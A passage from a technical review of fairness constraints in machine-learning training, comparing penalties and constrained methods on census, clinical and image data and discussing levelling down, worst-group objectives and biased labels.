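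The fairness penalty's contribution is less clear. Without early stopping, weight decay or flooding, MinDiff never beat ordinary training with the same thresholds in this table, even at width 5, where it had narrowed the gap most. With MinDiff and flooding, the widest network had an error of 4.7% and a gap of at most 10 points, while the ordinary network of that width had an error of 5.0% with no limit on its gap. Flooding must therefore have made the network more accurate in general, but the comparison doesn't include flooding without MinDiff. A developer who adopts this combination should also test the regulariser and thresholds without MinDiff.

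### Training with few group labels

Overfitting becomes worse when only a few records have a group label, because the penalty can use only those records, while the loss can use all of them. Labels are often scarce because users of an online service may not want to state their sex or ethnicity.

*FRAPPÉ* (Ţifrea, Lahoti et al., 2024) tested MinDiff on the Adult dataset with group labels for only 0.1% of the training data, a few dozen people. The gap in false positive rates disappeared for those people but grew on test data as training continued. Early stopping kept the test gap small but also stopped the network before it had learned the main task well. The result was barely better than a deliberately naive method that takes an ordinary model's decisions and switches a random share of them to the favourable outcome.

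Their remedy is to separate the two tasks. They first train an ordinary network on all the data, then leave it fixed and train a small correction that they add to its scores:

fair score = ordinary score + correction(x)

The correction minimises the distance between the new predictions and those of the ordinary model, trained without the fairness penalty, plus the weighted penalty. For linear and logistic regression, this provably has the same solution as training with the penalty from the start, whatever the weight. In linear regression, for example, a model's squared error equals the ordinary model's squared error plus the squared distance between their predictions. The ordinary model's error is fixed, so minimising the distance plus the penalty gives the same result as minimising the error plus the penalty.

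The evidence for neural networks is experimental. With group labels for everyone, the correction matched MinDiff's trade-offs on Adult, COMPAS and two sets of school records. Tracing the trade-off on Adult took about 12 minutes with the correction and 85 with MinDiff, because only the correction, not the whole network, has to be retrained for each weight on the fairness term. With group labels for 0.1% of people, both methods reached small gaps between groups on test data, but only the corrected network kept its error low. Ţifrea and colleagues present this experiment with few labels, which covers one dataset, as a proof of concept.

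Unlike group-specific thresholds, the correction uses a person's features and doesn't require their group at decision time. On the Adult dataset, it depended heavily on marital status and family relationship, so it can still treat men and women differently through features related to sex.

### Two ways to enforce a hard constraint

MinDiff gives its fairness term a fixed weight. A developer could instead set a limit on the difference between groups and let training adjust the weight. Kliachkin and colleagues tested several ways of doing this in a benchmark published at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2026. Their constraint limits the difference between the groups' average losses. This difference changes smoothly, so it needs no further surrogate.

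One family of methods uses the augmented Lagrangian:

loss(θ) + λv(θ) + (ρ/2)v(θ)²

Here v is the amount by which the difference in losses exceeds the limit, λ is the multiplier and ρ is a constant. When the difference is below the limit, an extra variable makes up the gap, so reducing the difference further brings no benefit in training.

The added squared term can make training settle where the ordinary Lagrangian can't. In the first section's example of minimising cos x subject to sin x ≤ 0.5, no fixed weight led to the solution, because the curve bulged upwards there. With the right multiplier (0.58) and ρ above about 1.54, the squared term makes the curve bend the other way at that point, so gradient steps that start nearby can settle on it. Ramirez and colleagues used an equivalent method, which damps changes in the multiplier, and found the correct solution at every limit they tried.

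The version that did best in the benchmark, SSL-ALM, also adds (μ/2)‖θ − z‖², which keeps the parameters θ close to a slowly moving reference point z. Each round has three steps:

1. The program estimates v on a small random sample and adds ηv to the multiplier, where η is a step size.
2. It moves θ one step down the gradient of the whole expression. For the squared term, it estimates v and the gradient of v on separate samples, because multiplying two estimates from the same sample would bias the result.
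3. It moves z part of the way towards θ.

The switching-subgradient method has no multipliers. At each step, it estimates the constraint violation on a random sample. If the violation is below a tolerance, the method takes a step that lowers the loss; otherwise, it takes a step that reduces the violation, regardless of the loss. The tolerance shrinks during training. The balance between accuracy and fairness therefore depends on how often each kind of step occurs and how large it is.

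### The Oklahoma income test

Kliachkin and colleagues compared the methods on census records for 17,917 people in Oklahoma. The task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, which was true of 30.8% of white people and 20.7% of others. They removed race from the features, trained a network with two hidden layers, and limited the difference in average loss between white and non-white people to 0.005. They ran each method ten times and tested it on about 1,800 people.

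In the table, independence measures differences between groups in selection rates, and separation measures differences in true and false positive rates. Sufficiency compares how often people in each group who received the same prediction had a high income. The last column is the Wasserstein distance, the average amount one group's predictions would have to move to match the other's. Lower values are better for all four measures.

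| Training | Error | Independence | Separation | Sufficiency | Distance between predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 20.9% | 0.098 | 0.155 | 0.061 | 0.183 |
| SSL-ALM | 22.3% | 0.083 | 0.108 | 0.046 | 0.170 |
| Augmented Lagrangian without z | 24.4% | 0.058 | 0.114 | 0.221 | 0.158 |
| Switching subgradient | 21.2% | 0.103 | 0.168 | 0.066 | 0.018 |
| Penalty (Fairret) | 21.1% | 0.091 | 0.141 | 0.056 | 0.059 |

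SSL-ALM improved all three fairness measures on test data. The separation measure fell by 30%, well beyond the variation between runs, while the error rate rose by 1.4 percentage points, or about 25 more people misclassified in the test set. The version without z had the most equal selection rates but the highest error, and its sufficiency measure rose from 0.057 in training to 0.221 on test data.

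The results combine the groups into a single measure, so they don't show whether non-white people with high incomes were recognised more often. Kliachkin and colleagues also didn't try group-specific thresholds on the unconstrained network. Given Cruz and Hardt's results on the same kind of data, SSL-ALM would need to outperform that approach.

The switching method satisfied the constraint best, and its predictions for the two groups were by far the closest. Yet its independence and separation were slightly worse than the baseline's, by amounts within the variation between runs. Kliachkin and colleagues' suggestion that it favoured a low loss over the constraint doesn't fit their finding that it met the constraint but failed to reduce the loss.

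### Equal losses with unequal decisions

Limiting the difference in loss can leave decisions unequal because the loss counts both kinds of mistake together, so two groups can have the same average loss but very different rates of each kind. Suppose the model for the 200 applicants gives a score of 0.9 to everyone it accepts and 0.1 to everyone it rejects. With the usual logarithmic loss, each correct decision has a loss of 0.105 and each mistake has a loss of 2.303. Group A has 20 mistakes and group B has 19. If the model wrongly accepted one more person from group B, both groups would have an average loss of 0.545 and the constraint would hold exactly. But the selection rates would be 56% and 26%, and the true positive rates would still be 80% and 60%.

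The other reason is that a network can equalise losses by becoming less confident. If every score is close to 0.5, every person's loss is close to 0.69, whether the decision is right or wrong. In the next example, the model misclassifies 10% of one group and 30% of the other throughout, and only the scores change.

| Scores for accepted and rejected people | Average loss, 10% wrong | Average loss, 30% wrong | Difference |
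|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.765 | 0.439 |
| 0.505 and 0.495 | 0.685 | 0.689 | 0.004 |

The second row meets the Oklahoma limit without changing any decisions. When scores are squeezed, the groups' predictions can also be close while their selection rates are far apart. If everyone in one group scored 0.51 and everyone in the other scored 0.49, the distance between the groups' predictions would be 0.02, but at a threshold of 0.5 the model would accept all of the first group and none of the second.

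The switching method probably did something like this. Its predictions clustered around the middle of the scale, and its validation loss was 0.57, compared with 0.45 for SSL-ALM. Every setting of the switching method that fully met the limit had a loss of at least 0.63, not far below the starting loss of about 0.7.

Constraining the selection rate itself avoids both problems if the surrogate is steep enough. Barthakur and Chamon (2025), in *Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints*, replaced the count of positive decisions with a steep S-shaped curve and required each group's rate on COMPAS to equal the overall rate. This gave the smallest differences in selection rates over ten random splits. A tolerance of 0.0001 did about as well, but 0.01 left a noticeably larger gap.

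They also tried prescribing the selection rate for each group. Models with a required rate of 50% were as accurate as those trained with the ordinary demographic parity constraint and had a similar gap between groups, but required rates of 10% or 90% produced models that gave nearly everyone the same prediction. Prescribing rates lets a developer prevent a model from closing the gap by lowering the better-off group's selection rate, but it doesn't ensure that the model selects the right people.

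### Do constraints work better than penalties?

Ramirez and colleagues argue that a non-negotiable requirement should be a constraint. They object that no penalty weight can reach some solutions, and that finding a suitable weight takes extra computation. Researchers usually retrain the network with each weight in a grid and keep the smallest one that meets the limit, as *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) did for its penalty baseline. In one example from Ramirez and colleagues, a network had to have at least half its parameters set to zero. A systematic search for the right penalty weight took seven full training runs, while a constrained method needed one. Adjusting the multiplier during a run added only 2% to 5% to the training time.

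The MinDiff results are consistent with the complaint about weights. In the narrowest network, raising the weight from 0.5 to 1.5 reduced the gap only from 40 to 37 points, so none of the weights tried brought it near the 10-point limit that Veldanda and colleagues later imposed with thresholds.

The Oklahoma data only partly support the argument. The Fairret penalty was hard to control, with a validation loss of 0.41 at a weight of 1 and 0.42 at 2, but 0.54 at 3 and 0.68 at 4. The loss of the augmented Lagrangian methods stayed between 0.42 and 0.46 across 12 settings, so a poor choice of setting mattered less. But with a weight of 1, the penalty had a lower loss than the SSL-ALM setting that Kliachkin and colleagues chose. It exceeded the limit by 0.010 on average, compared with 0.007 for SSL-ALM, a difference of less than half the standard deviation between runs. They chose a weight of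 3 for the main comparison because it met the constraint more closely, but the penalty fitted the data poorly at that weight.

A second test, on income in Virginia, divided people into five groups by marital status and allowed each group's loss to differ from the groups' average by up to 0.05. Ordinary training exceeded this limit for widowed, divorced and never-married people. Training with a tuned penalty met the limit for every group on the training data but eventually exceeded it for divorced people on the test data. The three constrained methods stayed within the limit for every group. Kliachkin and colleagues still judged the penalty's overall performance comparable, and considered the tuning it required its main disadvantage.

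The theoretical objection to penalties also has limits. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) restates a 2018 result by Menon and Williamson that, for demographic parity and equal opportunity, some penalty weight makes the penalised problem equivalent to the constrained one. The penalised problem minimises errors in predicting the label minus the weight times the errors in predicting the group, so it favours decisions that reveal little about group membership. The result concerns true error rates over the whole population and doesn't specify which weight to use. Barthakur and Chamon show that flexible networks can come close to a similar equivalence, but warn that a model trained with the right multipliers may still break the constraints.

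Their analysis also gives multipliers a practical use. In a well-behaved problem, the multiplier at the solution is the rate at which the loss falls as the limit is relaxed. If it is 0.4, relaxing the limit by 0.01 would lower the loss by about 0.004. A developer can compare multipliers to see which of several limits reduces accuracy the most, although for neural networks the relationship is only approximate.

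Neither approach solves the problem that Veldanda and colleagues found. A network that makes no training errors meets any limit on the training gap in error rates, so its multiplier does not rise. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a constraint met in training may fail on new data, but reply that penalties are no better. Setting the multipliers on held-out data, as Cotter and colleagues did, would keep them rising, but they would multiply a training gap that is already zero. A large network would probably still need early stopping or flooding.

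## Clinical prediction and who bears the cost of a smaller gap

Most experiments so far report a gap and an overall accuracy, which isn't enough to tell whether the worse-off group gained. Medical researchers have more often published results for each group, and these are mostly discouraging. When in-processing methods closed a gap, the worse-off group usually didn't benefit, and predictions often got worse for everyone. Medical researchers also use these methods most. *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* counted 267 clinical papers that tried to reduce bias, of which 176 used in-processing and only 31 used post-processing.

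### Why training may level down

In the example with 200 applicants, a developer can close the gap in true positive rates by lowering group A's rate to 60% instead of raising group B's to 80%. This is levelling down, because it makes results worse for the better-off group without improving them for the worse-off one.

Training narrows the gap through whichever change adds least to the loss. Suppose 12 of the 20 lowest-scoring accepted people in group A are qualified, as are 6 of the 20 highest-scoring rejected people in group B. Accepting the 20 from group B corrects 6 errors and creates 14, a net increase of 8. Rejecting the 20 from group A corrects 8 errors and creates 12, a net increase of 4. Training for accuracy therefore favours the rejections, even though they take places from 12 qualified people without giving anyone else a place.

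The most accurate way to equalise rates is usually to help the disadvantaged group and hold back the advantaged one. Rejecting someone with a 52% chance of being qualified adds only 0.04 expected errors (0.52 − 0.48), so the first few changes near the threshold barely reduce accuracy in either group. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved in 2017 that this combination is the most accurate when scores are calibrated, as Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell explain in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023).

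Mittelstadt and colleagues saw this pattern when they ran Fairlearn's exponentiated-gradient method on the Adult data. They constrained selection rates, true positive rates and true negative rates in turn. Each time, the constrained rate rose for the disadvantaged group and fell for the advantaged one. The experiment doesn't show whether the advantaged group's loss was necessary.

### Risk models built from hospital records

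In *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) trained neural networks on three databases, covering 25 combinations of database, outcome and protected characteristic.

| Database | Patients | Outcomes | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford hospitals | 198,644 | Death in hospital, stay of a week or more, readmission within 30 days | Race and ethnicity, sex, age |
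| US insurance claims | 8,074,571 | Stay of a week or more, readmission within 30 days | Sex, age |
| Intensive care in Boston | 26,170 | Death in intensive care, death in hospital, intensive care for over 3 days, intensive care for over 7 days | Race and ethnicity, sex, age |

Pfohl and colleagues used six fairness penalties, each of which compared a group's predicted risks with those of all patients. Two covered everyone in the group (demographic parity), two covered only patients who had the outcome (equal opportunity), and two covered patients with and without the outcome separately (equalised odds). In each pair, one penalty compared averages and the other compared whole distributions. The researchers trained networks at ten penalty weights and compared them with the same network trained without a penalty.

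Their main performance measure was AUROC, the probability that a random patient who had the outcome scores higher than a random patient who didn't. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. With few exceptions, heavier penalties for equal opportunity or equalised odds steadily reduced performance in every group. In one case, readmission at Stanford, the heaviest equal opportunity penalty increased the measured difference it was meant to reduce, between men and women, from 0.0056 to 0.0069.

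Calibration within groups also generally got worse under these penalties. The ordinary networks' predicted risks had been close to the actual rates in every group. Doctors often treat patients above a fixed level of risk, so if a model understates risk for one group, patients in that group can miss treatment even if error rates are equal across groups.

Demographic parity can conflict with calibration. At Stanford, 0.6% of patients aged 30 to 44 died in hospital, compared with 4.0% of those aged 75 to 89. A model that gave both groups the same distribution of predicted risks would have to overstate the risk for younger patients, understate it for older ones, or both.

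Pfohl and colleagues also measured how often patients in one group who had the outcome ranked above patients in other groups who didn't. This matters when a hospital ranks all patients on one list. The ranking mostly became less accurate as the penalty grew, though in some cases it improved for one group while getting worse for others.

The clearest exception to the general decline came from adding a demographic parity penalty to a model predicting readmission at Stanford. Without the penalty, the model's AUROC was 0.66 for Black patients and between 0.71 and 0.80 for the other groups. With the penalty, it rose to 0.69 for Black patients. But the test set contained only about 45 readmissions of Black patients, and this result was one of a very large number of comparisons, so it could be due to chance.

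Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that penalties may cause a larger performance loss than true constraints would, and mention the proxy-Lagrangian method as a possible improvement. Their results are strong evidence that matching score distributions damages clinical models, but weaker evidence about constraints that allow some difference between groups.

### Chest X-rays and other medical images

In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022), Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues tested penalties and a constrained method on two large public sets of X-rays. Their networks predicted whether a patient had a fracture, a collapsed lung or no abnormality. The baselines were ordinary training, a separate model for each group, and balanced training, which trains the network on equal numbers of images from each group. Four methods were designed to achieve equalised odds and three to improve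 results for the worst-off group.

The ordinary models performed much worse for older patients. Differences by race depended on the measure. When predicting "no abnormality" at the same threshold for both groups, the model wrongly cleared a larger share of sick Black patients than of sick white patients, but it also correctly cleared a larger share of healthy Black patients than of healthy white patients. AUROC did not differ significantly between the two groups, so the difference in error rates may come more from the threshold than from poorer ranking.

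Zhang and colleagues then increased the weights on three of the fairness penalties. All three eventually equalised the error rates between ethnic groups, but none improved any performance measure for any group. Any gain in the true positive rate came with more false positives, and AUROC fell sharply at the weights that closed the gap. This is worse than levelling down, because the model became worse even for the group the penalty was meant to help. The detailed results by weight cover only the penalties, not the constrained method, an augmented Lagrangian.

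The evidence from other kinds of medical images is broader but less specific to fairness constraints. *MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022) compared ordinary training with ten other methods, including resampling, adversarial training and worst-group training. The study trained more than 7,000 models on ten datasets, including X-rays, skin photographs, retinal images and brain scans. None of the ten methods significantly beat ordinary training on overall AUROC, the worst-off group's AUROC or the gap between groups. The same was true when the models were tested on images from a different source.

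This doesn't prove that the methods have no effect. The test compares average ranks across about 20 combinations of dataset and protected characteristic. By the standard formula, a method counts as significantly better than ordinary training only if it ranks, on average, more than three places higher out of eleven. SWAD, which averages network parameters over many training steps and ignores groups, ranked first for both overall and worst-group performance but did not meet that threshold.

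Changing how the final model is chosen did help, even without a fairness method in training. Developers usually keep the model with the best overall result on held-out data. Zong and colleagues instead considered only models where no group could do better without another doing worse, then chose the one with the best result for its worst-off group. This significantly improved worst-group AUROC without a significant loss overall.

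Newer studies report mixed results. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) reports worst-group scores between 80.3 and 86.5 for 14 methods on a set of skin images. Standard deviations were 1.5 to 3.7 points, so most methods are hard to tell apart. In *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (2026), fairness methods tended to slightly reduce the gap in true positive rates on chest X-rays, while performance fell more on a set of brain scans.

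*Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, a study of pneumonia detection in men and women, reports a more encouraging result. Adversarial training alone cut the AUROC gap to 0.003, compared with 0.027 for balanced sampling alone. Combining the two methods kept overall performance and reduced the excess of false positives among women. However, the true positive rate rose more for men, which widened that gap and made the model less fair by the equal opportunity criterion, which compares true positive rates.

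### Worse for everyone in computer vision

Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, offer an explanation for why fairness methods can harm every group in image models. They split a group's expected error into three parts: noise in the labels (N), error that remains because the model cannot fit the pattern (B, for bias), and error that depends on which examples happened to be in the training set (V, for variance). The gap between groups is then:

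|N_A + B_A + V_A − (N_B + B_B + V_B)|

A large network can fit every training label, so B is close to zero. Most image datasets have only one label per picture, so N drops out too. This leaves |V_A − V_B|, the difference in how well the network generalises to new members of each group. A penalty on training errors can't measure that difference, for the same reason that MinDiff switched off in large networks. But a fairness method can shrink the gap on new data by making the network worse overall, since a classifier that guesses at random has equal error rates for both groups.

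Zietlow and colleagues tested oversampling, adversarial training, fairness penalties and several other methods on the CelebA photographs, with men and women as the groups. Compared with the matching unconstrained network, every existing method lowered accuracy for the worse-off group, on average over 13 labels such as whether a person wears glasses. All but one also lowered true positive rates, even though the gap in those rates was a main measure of fairness.

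Their own method tries to reduce V directly by giving the network more varied examples. After each training step, it uses held-out data to find the worst-off group. An image generator then blends similar photographs from that group into new ones, which are added to the training set. The table shows averages over 32 labels. With four groups, each is defined by sex and whether the label applies.

| Groups, training images | Training | Accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | True positive rate gap by sex |
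|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, 10,000 | Ordinary | 89.4% | 85.7% | 23.2 points |
| Two, 10,000 | New images for worst group | 89.6% | 85.9% | 25.0 points |
| Four, 10,000 | Ordinary | 85.7% | 62.2% | 19.4 points |
| Four, 10,000 | New images for worst group | 84.9% | 64.4% | 13.3 points |
| Four, 160,000 | Ordinary | 87.4% | 61.7% | 22.0 points |
| Four, 160,000 | New images for worst group | 85.8% | 68.1% | 12.3 points |

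With four groups and the full training set, the worst-off group gained more than six points, and overall accuracy fell by less than two. This is good evidence that a smaller gap need not come from levelling down. With two groups, the worse-off group gained slightly but the gap in true positive rates widened, so a limit on the gap could have ruled out the better model.

### The case against equality as a default

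Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that researchers have unintentionally adopted a contested ethical position, strict egalitarianism, which holds that only equality matters. An equality constraint requires two rates to match without specifying what they should be, so training selects the matching rates that give the highest accuracy. In effect, developers treat equality as the only goal apart from accuracy. The standard objection to strict egalitarianism is that it favours making everyone worse off over leaving some people better off than others.

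Their main example is an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases in Black patients than in white ones. The developer can flag more Black patients whose results are uncertain. This catches more cancers but also sends more healthy people for scans, and at some point the false alarms become unacceptable. If a gap remains, the only way to close it is to miss more cancers in white patients, which satisfies equal opportunity without helping any Black patients.

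Levelling down can also express contempt. In 1971, the US Supreme Court allowed Jackson, Mississippi, to close its public swimming pools instead of integrating them. The closure treated Black and white residents equally by denying pools to both, but it also made clear that the city would rather give up its pools than let Black and white residents share them.

Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that levelling down is sometimes justified. To support same-sex couples, Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the courts decided whether those couples could marry. A developer might similarly withhold an accurate model until it works for everyone. But these are deliberate choices with a stated purpose, whereas a training program levels down because that is the easiest way to meet the constraint.

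The argument is convincing for diagnosis, where a correct result for one patient doesn't depend on a wrong one for another. It is weaker as a description of how often levelling down occurs. The Fairlearn test also raised the disadvantaged group's rates. Russell co-wrote both this paper and the computer vision study, so the two are not independent.

### Floors for every group

The remedy that Mittelstadt and colleagues propose is to replace the limit on the gap with a minimum rate for each group:

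minimise the loss over θ, subject to M_g(θ) ≥ τ for every group g

Here M_g is the chosen rate for group g, and τ is the floor. With a floor of 80% on the true positive rate, lowering group A's rate would break the constraint, so the model has to accept more qualified people from group B. In the earlier calculation, this adds eight errors, while levelling down adds four.

They tested the idea on the Adult dataset by moving group-specific thresholds. Under demographic parity, men's selection rate fell as women's rose. Under a rising floor, women's rate rose until it matched men's, and then both rose together. Reaching equality this way reduced accuracy more than ordinary demographic parity did. A lower floor that gave women the same selection rate as demographic parity, but left men's unchanged, was more accurate. These results are for training data, so they show how the constraint works but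 not how well it holds for new people.

Some evidence suggests that floors of this kind can reduce accuracy on new data. Cotter and colleagues included them among the constraints in their business listings test, where constrained training removed most of the violation but raised the error rate by more than six points.

A model can meet a minimum true positive rate by flagging everyone, so in medicine a developer would also need to limit false positives. A high minimum might then be impossible to meet for a group that is harder to diagnose. *OxEnsemble* (2025) still recommends minimum rates over equal ones for medical imaging, because levelling down can be fatal for patients.

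### Training for the worst-off group

Another option is to drop the fixed floor and make the worst-off group's result as good as possible:

minimise over θ the largest of the groups' error rates

GroupDRO, the best-known method of this kind, multiplies each group's weight by exp(η × loss) after every batch of training data, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. A larger η makes the weights change faster. If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.2 and 0.6, then with η = 1 their weights become about 0.40 and 0.60. Training then concentrates on the second group until its loss falls or another group's becomes larger.

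The objective avoids levelling down because worsening the better-off group's results never improves the objective. Zhang and colleagues add that a developer can always equalize such a model's rates across groups by degrading the other groups' results, but that the reverse is much harder.

In tests, though, worst-group training has helped little. On chest X-rays, GroupDRO and two methods that don't use group labels did no better than balanced training for the worst-off group on any measure. Those two methods also tended to produce worse, less calibrated models. *MEDFAIR* found no significant gain from GroupDRO either. The likely reason is again that large networks can bring every group's training loss close to zero, after which changing the weights has little effect. The approaches that did help, model selection in *MEDFAIR* and new images in the CelebA study, both used held-out data to identify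 the worst-off group.

*Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (2026) proposes penalizing the largest disparity across several characteristics at once. It approximates the maximum with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which changes smoothly enough for gradient training. Because this penalty targets a disparity, it could in principle reward levelling down, unlike an objective based on the worst-off group's own error.

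### Equality when places are scarce

The case for equality is stronger when people compete for the same thing. Zong and colleagues suggest aiming for equal performance across groups in decisions such as who gets an intensive care bed. For diagnosis, they suggest making performance as good as possible for the group the model serves worst. If a hospital has only ten beds, giving one group an extra bed leaves one fewer for another group. Moving beds between groups isn't levelling down, because someone gains from each loss.

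Mittelstadt and colleagues make a similar exception. They cite college sports in the United States, where prestigious men's teams have received far more money than women's teams. Most colleges couldn't afford to fund every team at that level, so fairness may require cutting the men's budgets.

Some researchers defend equality even when nothing scarce is being divided. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite Kuppler and colleagues, who see no obvious reason why some people should deserve more prediction errors than others. On this view, a patient has a complaint if a hospital's system serves them less well than others, even if nobody could improve it for them. That may be a good reason to collect better data or to delay using the system, but it doesn't follow that the hospital should miss more cancers in other patients.

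Many medical decisions involve both diagnosis and allocation. A classifier can flag one more X-ray without removing the flag from another, but a radiologist has time to check only a limited number. If a hospital can add staff, it should look first for improvements that help the worse-off group without harming anyone else. If its capacity is fixed, it has to decide how to share the checks, and equalizing true positive rates across groups is one defensible way to do that.

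## Biased labels, new populations and later effects

A fairness constraint usually lowers accuracy somewhat, but it can make a classifier more accurate when the training labels are biased against one group. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved this for equal opportunity under a simple model of the bias. Their theorem is the strongest theoretical argument for constrained training because it applies even to a developer who cares only about accuracy.

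### How equal opportunity can correct biased labels

In the model, group A's labels are accurate, but each of group B's positive labels has been changed to negative with probability ν. Group B makes up a share r of the population. The best possible classifier accepts the same share of each group and has the same error rate, η, in both. The classifier may treat the groups differently.

Suppose each group has 1,000 applicants, half with strong applications and half with weak ones. In both groups, 90% of the strong applicants and 10% of the weak ones are qualified. The best classifier accepts the strong applicants and rejects the weak ones, so its error rate, η, is 0.1. A prejudiced assessor has recorded 60% of group B's qualified applicants as unqualified.

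| Group B | Applicants | Truly qualified | Recorded as qualified | Recorded as unqualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong application | 500 | 450 | 180 | 320 |
| Weak application | 500 | 50 | 20 | 480 |

Most of group B's strong applicants have negative labels, so ordinary training rejects the whole group. According to the labels, this makes 200 errors in group B, while accepting the strong applicants would make 340. The actual number of errors is 500 if everyone is rejected and 100 if the strong applicants are accepted.

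Under equal opportunity, the model can reject everyone in one group only if it rejects everyone in both. Rejecting everyone in group A, where the labels are accurate, produces 500 errors. Rejecting everyone in both groups gives 700 apparent errors, while accepting the strong applicants in both gives 440. Constrained training therefore finds the best classifier, and true accuracy rises from 70% to 90%.

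The key step in the proof is that the best classifier still satisfies the constraint on the biased data. The labels were changed at random, so the remaining recorded positives are a random sample of the true ones. In group B, the best classifier accepts 180 of the 200 people recorded as qualified and 450 of the 500 who are truly qualified, so its true positive rate is 90% on both the biased and the true labels.

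A developer who tested both models on equally biased data would wrongly conclude that the constraint reduced accuracy, because measured accuracy would fall from 85% without the constraint to 78% with it.

The theorem also covers missing records. If β₊ and β₋ are the shares of group B's true positives and true negatives that remain in the data, training with the constraint finds the best classifier when:

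(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0

The first condition ensures that rejecting everyone looks worse than using the best classifier, and the second does the same for accepting everyone. In the example, the left-hand sides are 0.26 and 0.86. Both conditions hold, however severe the bias, if group B is at most a third of the population, η is below a quarter, and some of group B's positives remain in the data with correct labels. In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2023) proved that the conditions are exact and extended the result to cases where some people are harder to classify than others.

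Equalised odds doesn't work here because mislabelling distorts the false positive rate. The best classifier accepts 320 of the 800 people in group B who are recorded as unqualified, which gives an apparent false positive rate of 40%, compared with 10% in group A. The constraint would exclude this classifier even though the true rates are equal.

Blum and Stangl say that demographic parity fails too, but their counterexample depends on missing records. When no records are missing, the best classifier still selects half of each group, because changing labels doesn't change whom a classifier accepts. It also has the fewest apparent errors of any classifier that satisfies demographic parity, under the same condition as for equal opportunity.

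Reweighting group B's positives until they make up the same share as in group A corrects either missing positives or random mislabelling, but it can fail when labels are wrong and negatives are also missing. Suppose group B has 20 qualified and 60 unqualified people, but two thirds of the unqualified are missing from the data and half the qualified are labelled negative. The data then show 10 positives among 40 people. This matches the true share of 25%, so reweighting changes nothing.

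### When the errors aren't random

The argument fails if mislabelling depends on a person's features. In the next table, the assessor still mislabels 300 of group B's 500 qualified applicants, but not always at random. The last two columns show the true positive rates after training with the constraint, assuming training can accept some strong applicants and reject others.

| Who is mislabelled | Apparent true positive rate of the best classifier, group B | Effect of the constraint | True rate, A | True rate, B |
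|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random 60% of the qualified | 90% | Accepts all strong applicants | 90% | 90% |
| All 50 qualified weak applicants and 250 strong ones | 100% | Rejects a tenth of group B's strong applicants | 90% | 81% |
| 300 strong applicants | 75% | Rejects a sixth of group A's strong applicants | 75% | 90% |

In the second case, the classifier satisfies equal opportunity on the recorded labels, but qualified people in group B are still worse off. In the third, the constraint makes group A worse off to match a disadvantage that doesn't exist. The constraint still helps group B in all three cases, because a classifier trained without it would reject everyone in that group. But training with the constraint no longer finds the best classifier, and this can't be detected from the recorded labels.

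Even random label errors distort the measured true positive rate if some unqualified people have positive labels. Sharma and Deshpande show that the measured rate is then a weighted average of the actual true positive rate and the false positive rate. If a fifth of group B's recorded positives are unqualified, and the actual true positive rate is 90% and the false positive rate is 10%, the measured true positive rate is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10%, or 74%.

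The theorem also assumes that the groups have equal shares of qualified people. Blum and Stangl defend this assumption for some settings by citing crimes that different groups commit at similar rates but that police arrest them for at very different rates. Where the true shares differ, the constraint can rule out the best classifier even with perfect labels. A developer therefore needs evidence about how the labels went wrong, such as a second assessment of a random sample of applicants.

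### Experiments with deliberately biased data

Sharma, Deshpande and Ratn (2023), in *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias*, added bias to the training data of Adult, COMPAS, Bank, German Credit and an artificial dataset, and left the test data unchanged. They removed up to 90% of the disadvantaged group's positive examples, negative examples or both, in 100 combinations. Separately, they changed up to 90% of that group's positive labels to negative. They trained each method five times at every setting.

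| Method | Type | Results as the bias increased |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Pre-processing | Stable |
| Adaptive reweighting | Pre-processing | Stable, with smaller gaps |
| Exponentiated gradient | Constraint | Stable, with smaller gaps |
| Grid search | Constraint | Very unstable |
| Prejudice Remover | Penalty | Very unstable |
| Equalised odds correction | Post-processing | Gap stable, except on German Credit |
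| Ordinary logistic regression | None | Fairly stable |

The three most stable methods held up under missing positives, missing negatives and changed labels. Grid search and exponentiated gradient come from the same reductions approach, so a fairness constraint alone doesn't protect a model from biased data. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the random mixture of models may help. Their theoretical explanation for reweighting is too loose to explain much, since it allows a loss 16 times the lowest achievable even when all four combinations of group and label are equally common.

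The experiments don't test Blum and Stangl's theorem directly. Exponentiated gradient used equalised odds, which under the theorem can't recover the best classifier from mislabelled data, and a stable result isn't necessarily the best one. Ordinary logistic regression also didn't collapse as it does in the theory, and was often fairer than many of the fairness methods. One likely reason is that a single linear model uses mostly the same weights for both groups, so group A's accurate labels also improve its predictions for group B. The problem Blum and Stangl describe arises only when the groups need different classifiers.

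An ordinary model trained on the original data was often both fairer and more accurate than one trained on biased data with a fairness method. If a developer can correct the records, doing so may help more than adding a fairness constraint.

### Other states and later years

A model can also lose its fairness when an agency uses it somewhere new. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Retiring Adult*, the paper that introduced the census tasks Cruz and Hardt later used. They trained boosted trees to predict income in one US state and tested them in the others, using both ordinary models and models with group-specific thresholds that gave equal selection rates in the training state. Both accuracy and the gap between racial groups varied widely and unpredictably from state to state. A model that satisfied demographic parity or equal opportunity in its training state could violate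 that same criterion elsewhere.

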